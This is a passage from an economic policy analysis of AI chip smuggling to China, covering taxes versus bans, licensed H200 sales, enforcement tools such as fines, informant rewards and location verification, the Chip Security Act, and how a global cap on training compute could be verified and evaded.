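Becker and colleagues also argue that a tax can reduce consumption more than a ban. Suppose enforcement has raised the underground price of a good to $100, and the good costs $20 to make lawfully. If the government legalised it with a tax of $79, lawful sellers would charge $99 and take over the market. Buyers would use about as much as before, but the $79 would become public revenue instead of covering sellers' costs of secrecy and imprisonment. The government would still have to threaten tax evaders with punishment, though it would rarely have to punish them. A harsher threat would let it raise the tax further, which could push consumption below its level under the ban.

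This argument assumes that the underground price equals smugglers' costs, but much of the price of B300 servers is probably scarcity rent. To drive smugglers out, a lawful seller would have to undercut their costs, not just the current price. If those costs are $1.54 million, the tax on a $550,000 server could be at most about $990,000. At an elasticity of −0.5, buyers would take about 40 percent more servers at $1.54 million than at the current $3 million. The ban therefore keeps out more computing power than such a tax would, at least until new smugglers enter the market and drive the price down to their costs.

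A tax is also a weak tool for keeping out nearly all chips. At the same elasticity, the price has to quadruple before buyers buy half as many.

The US government has tried two ways of taking a share of chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales there. Later that month, Kress said the government had not published a regulation codifying the agreement, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). For the H200, the government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. It may charge an import duty on chips bound for China because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

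Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so the tariff raised at most about $600 million. If Nvidia passed on the whole tariff, buyers with a price elasticity of −0.5 would order about 11 percent fewer chips. The volume limit, which is half of what the supplier ships to American customers, affects how many chips China may buy much more than the tariff does. A tariff also raises no revenue from chips that Chinese customs turn back.

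Auctioning a fixed number of export licences would let Washington choose the quantity and still collect the scarcity rent. In January 2026, resellers in China were asking about $110,000 above the list price for a server with eight H200s. An auction could have captured much of that premium if Beijing had let the chips in.

### What licensed H200 sales can achieve

Licensed sales give buyers an alternative, which reduces demand for smuggled chips and therefore smugglers' rent, without changing any of the costs in the break-even formula. Becker and colleagues similarly favour discouraging demand for an illegal good, because the government then needs to spend less on enforcement. The H20 episode of 2025 provides some evidence that this works for chips, since the trade in smuggled B200s went quiet when Nvidia announced that H20 licences were coming.

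But the licensed chips also add to China's computing power. A B300 is probably at least two and a half times as powerful as an H200, so every ten licensed H200s would have to replace four smuggled B300s to keep China's total from rising. That is unlikely, because many firms that would buy an H200 at $27,000 would never have paid a smuggler's price. Licensing can take business from smugglers and raise revenue, but it is a poor way to limit China's computing power.

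Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the policy on other grounds, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express). Beijing admitted too few of the chips in 2026 to test this claim properly. When Nvidia stopped shipping them in November, licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. An analyst quoted in the article thought the company wanted to reassure regulators.

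While chips are scarce, each chip sold to China under licence is one fewer for other customers. The Gain AI Act, which Nvidia lobbied against in 2025, would have given American companies the first chance to buy. Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

### Raising smugglers' costs

Other tools do act on the terms of the formula. Some of them catch smugglers only after the goods have arrived, which the original formula leaves out. If q is the chance that a supplier whose server got through is punished later, the break-even price becomes:

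P = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p) + qF

Late punishment adds only qF, because the supplier doesn't have to replace the server.

The table changes one thing at a time for the illustrative server, with a lawful cost c of $550,000, an avoidance cost A of $100,000, a punishment F of $400,000 and a chance of capture p of 20 percent:

| Change | Term | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $912,500 |
| Courts double the punishment | F | $1,012,500 |
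| Stricter checks on buyers add $100,000 to the cost of secrecy | A | $1,037,500 |
| Informants raise the chance of capture to 30 percent | p | $1,100,000 |
| Location checks lead to punishment for half of deliveries | q | $1,112,500 |
| The checks also disable those servers before the buyer pays | p | $2,225,000 |

All of these prices are well below $3 million. If servers in China really sell for that much, a smuggler who can get them would still make money in every row. For now, a tool reduces deliveries mainly if it cuts off smugglers' access to servers or removes the servers. Tools that only make smuggling more expensive will matter more if the scarcity rent disappears.

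**Fines and prison terms** raise F. Economists usually prefer fines, because the government receives the money, whereas imprisonment harms the prisoner and uses taxpayers' money. But a fine deters only people who can pay it, and Hao Global, the company in the Texas case, had almost no assets. Prison is the more serious threat for the owner of a shell company, while fines suit manufacturers. A fine of twice the value of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would be $5 billion, only about a week's profit for Nvidia, which earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October. No study has measured the effect of punishment on chip prices, and the drug studies that Pollack and Reuter reviewed give little reason to expect a large one.

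**Duties on makers and resellers** raise A, because a front company has to look more like a real customer, and they can also stop a sale. Nvidia and the server makers are currently responsible for what a reseller does only if they know it intends to divert the chips, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers break American law themselves when they divert chips, but tracing a server through their records usually requires a foreign government's help.

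Jensen Huang told senators that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). A manufacturer can still learn something by trying to inspect a buyer's chips. Huang said Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's chips, got the impression that the company did not want it to see all the boxes, and stopped selling to it. By then Megaspeed had bought chips worth billions of dollars.

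Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough checks on a buyer's identity and ownership as moderately effective. They rate checks of export documents as weak, because smugglers can forge papers, and on-site inspections as strong but expensive. These ratings are judgments, not measurements. Because BIS is short of staff, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet. The best evidence from an actual case is the order by Stanley Yi Zheng's group that a supplier's compliance checks stopped.

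Becker and colleagues would direct enforcement at marginal suppliers, the ones who barely cover their costs. Driving them out raises the price, while raising an efficient supplier's costs mostly reduces its profit. They expect marginal suppliers to be small, young and financially weak. This advice currently suits chips poorly, because few people can obtain servers and closing a large channel removes the most supply. Becker and colleagues also note that targeting marginal suppliers has no advantage if society places no value on smugglers' profits.

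The advice is more useful for deciding whom to check before a sale. High prices attract new front companies, and a new cloud company is easy to question if it orders thousands of servers but has no building to put them in. These checks also make honest start-ups wait longer for their servers.

**Rewards for informants** raise both p and q. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which still needed a vote in the House. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that an informant would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines the government collects, and that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. On a penalty the size of the one Applied Materials paid, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million.

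These rewards threaten large schemes most. Anyone who helped set up thousands of fake servers in a warehouse could have reported it. Smugglers would have to pay their helpers more or use fewer of them, which also raises A. But the reward is a share of a fine, so an informant gets nothing for exposing a shell company that can't pay. There is no evidence yet on how well rewards work for chips. China's reward scheme for reports of mineral smuggling had no visible effect on prices, though officials had probably stopped most of the trade already.

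### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A manufacturer that knows where its chips are can stop selling to a customer whose chips turn up in China. The customer then loses all future orders as well as paying the fine, and those orders could be worth much more than the fine. This is the strongest argument for location checks, because by the time a check finds a chip in Shenzhen, it is usually too late to seize it.

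The usual proposal for verifying a chip's location is to time its signed replies to servers in known places. Each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most about 100 kilometres of optical fibre between the chip and the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald says the method relies on a feature modern chips already have, and the article reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100.

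Ordinary network traffic delays replies by varying amounts, so the check has to allow some slack, and a chip could be moved some distance and still pass. A few milliseconds of slack matter little in Malaysia but a lot in Taiwan, which is less than 200 kilometres from mainland China. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose building a radio into the chip's package to make the timing more exact, and halting chips that fail the check. They have tested the timing only in simulation.

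Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, is less demanding. Customers install and run it themselves, and it cannot switch a chip off. When the software was optional, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It also promised to inspect some sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

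The software then covered just over 100,000 chips, fewer than the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025 alone. Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses or removes the software.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would put location checks into law. The original bill, as published by the US Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves. A later draft from the House Rules Committee also accepted on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that still controls the chips. The version in the defence bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland. If the department accepts paperwork, the law will add little to the checks that smugglers already evade. The bill would also oblige manufacturers to report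 credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*). In early December, Eastland's sources said that leaders of both houses and Senator Scott had agreed to include it in the final annual defence bill. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill and President Trump had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Before news of the agreement, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, had estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

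Opponents object that a tracking feature could become a security hole. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares such a feature with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device with built-in government access in which a researcher found a serious flaw in 1994. The comparison is fair for a remote off switch, which an attacker could use against an honest data centre, but weaker for a check that only measures how quickly a chip replies. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that argument is harder to make now that Nvidia requires some customers to use tracking.

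### The case for looser controls and the case for stricter ones

In 2025 Huang estimated that China's AI market was worth $50 billion to Nvidia and growing by half each year. He said that China had about half of the world's AI researchers, and that their work should run on American technology so that this technology becomes the global standard. He told reporters that restrictions had not slowed China and that Chinese buyers would not accept deliberately weakened chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

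Beijing's rejection of the H20 supports the last point. The best evidence that controls help Chinese rivals is the money those rivals can now raise. Moore Threads, a graphics chip designer founded by a former Nvidia executive, raised 8 billion yuan when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). This is better evidence than a rising share price because the company can spend the money on new designs, though it still needs a factory to make them.

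The claim that restrictions have not slowed China is harder to defend. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on banned Blackwell chips. If so, some of China's progress came from hardware the controls were meant to keep out. The patterns can't show whether the developers used smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad, which was often lawful at the time.

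The high price of a B300 in China, despite competition from Huawei, is stronger evidence for strict controls. But if demand for AI slowed, other customers might no longer buy every chip that China cannot, and Nvidia's argument about lost revenue would be more convincing.

Two more measures in the defence bill follow the stricter approach. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a larger role in reviewing rule changes. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking tools to China. By slowing Huawei's suppliers, it would leave Chinese firms with fewer substitutes for smuggled chips and make their demand for those chips less elastic. This would reduce China's computing power but increase smugglers' earnings.

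Nvidia signalled in late November that it was now open to government limits on exports to American adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It was under investigation at the time, so its change of position may reflect political pressure more than a new view of the economics.

### A worldwide limit on computing power

Some researchers want governments to limit the computing power used to train an AI model, because they fear that more powerful systems could cause catastrophic harm or escape human control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which governments would cap chip production, license large users and keep a worldwide register of chips, and the hardware would stop when a training run passed the limit. One ceiling it mentions is 10²⁵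 operations for a single run. The paper does not claim that governments are ready to agree to this system.

Under today's export controls, a chip smuggler buys in a lawful market and sells in a forbidden one. If the limit applied everywhere and every new chip were registered, there would be no open market to divert chips from. A cheat would have to persuade an owner to give up chips that inspectors expect to find, which would make c and A much higher. But many chips would still have permitted uses, such as running finished models, and their owner could break the rules by training a forbidden model on them without moving anything across a border.

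Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40 percent of that, 3,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and a cheat would need less than half a percent of them. Their owners have already paid for them and would only have to cover the cost of hiding and running them. Old chips would also lose value more slowly than they do now, because a cap on production would keep better ones off the market. They can even gain value, as they did in China in early 2026, when the price of A100 servers tripled.

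New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. Ansari warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that this advantage is shrinking as more countries build up their own production. On-chip meters that count operations could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

Large data centres also draw a lot of power. At 12 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 3,000 H100s need about 4.5 megawatts, as much as many factories use. If the limit were ten times higher, a cheat would need 30,000 chips and 45 megawatts to break it in the same time, which would be much harder to hide. Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published how often they would give false alarms.

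A successful limit also makes cheating more rewarding. If it halved the computing power available and demand had an elasticity of −0.5, each remaining chip would be worth four times as much. Let G be what a cheat gains if nobody notices and L what it loses if somebody does. Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection reaches:

G / (G + L)

If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from evading the controls, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter evasion. If the gain then quadruples and the loss stays the same, the chance has to rise to 50 percent.

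A government or a leading developer could gain far more from evading a limit than the chips cost, because it might be the only one with a more powerful model. But many developers train larger models because they fear that their rivals will, and a limit they trusted would remove that reason. The strength of this effect depends on whether each side can see that the others comply.

Because courts can't imprison a state, the penalty L would be retaliation and lost trust. These are hard to set in advance, so most of the deterrence has to come from detection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and can split one training run between them. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting known sites, counting chips and installing cameras.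 Interviews and whistleblower protection would help find undeclared chips.

Scher and Thiergart suggest checking what known chips are doing by restricting how much data can pass between groups of them. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not work together on a large training run. They think most of the technical methods need years of research, and that inspectors with enough access could often take their place in the meantime. Ansari adds that the hardware need not be tamper-proof if inspectors can detect tampering, which is how nuclear inspectors work.

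Export controls could help such an agreement because they concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. Avellar and Grunewald also see the controls as a chance to test inspections and location checks before a treaty depends on those methods. But controls could also hinder an agreement, because every smuggled server adds to the hidden stock that inspectors would have to find, whereas a licensed H200 starts out with a known owner.
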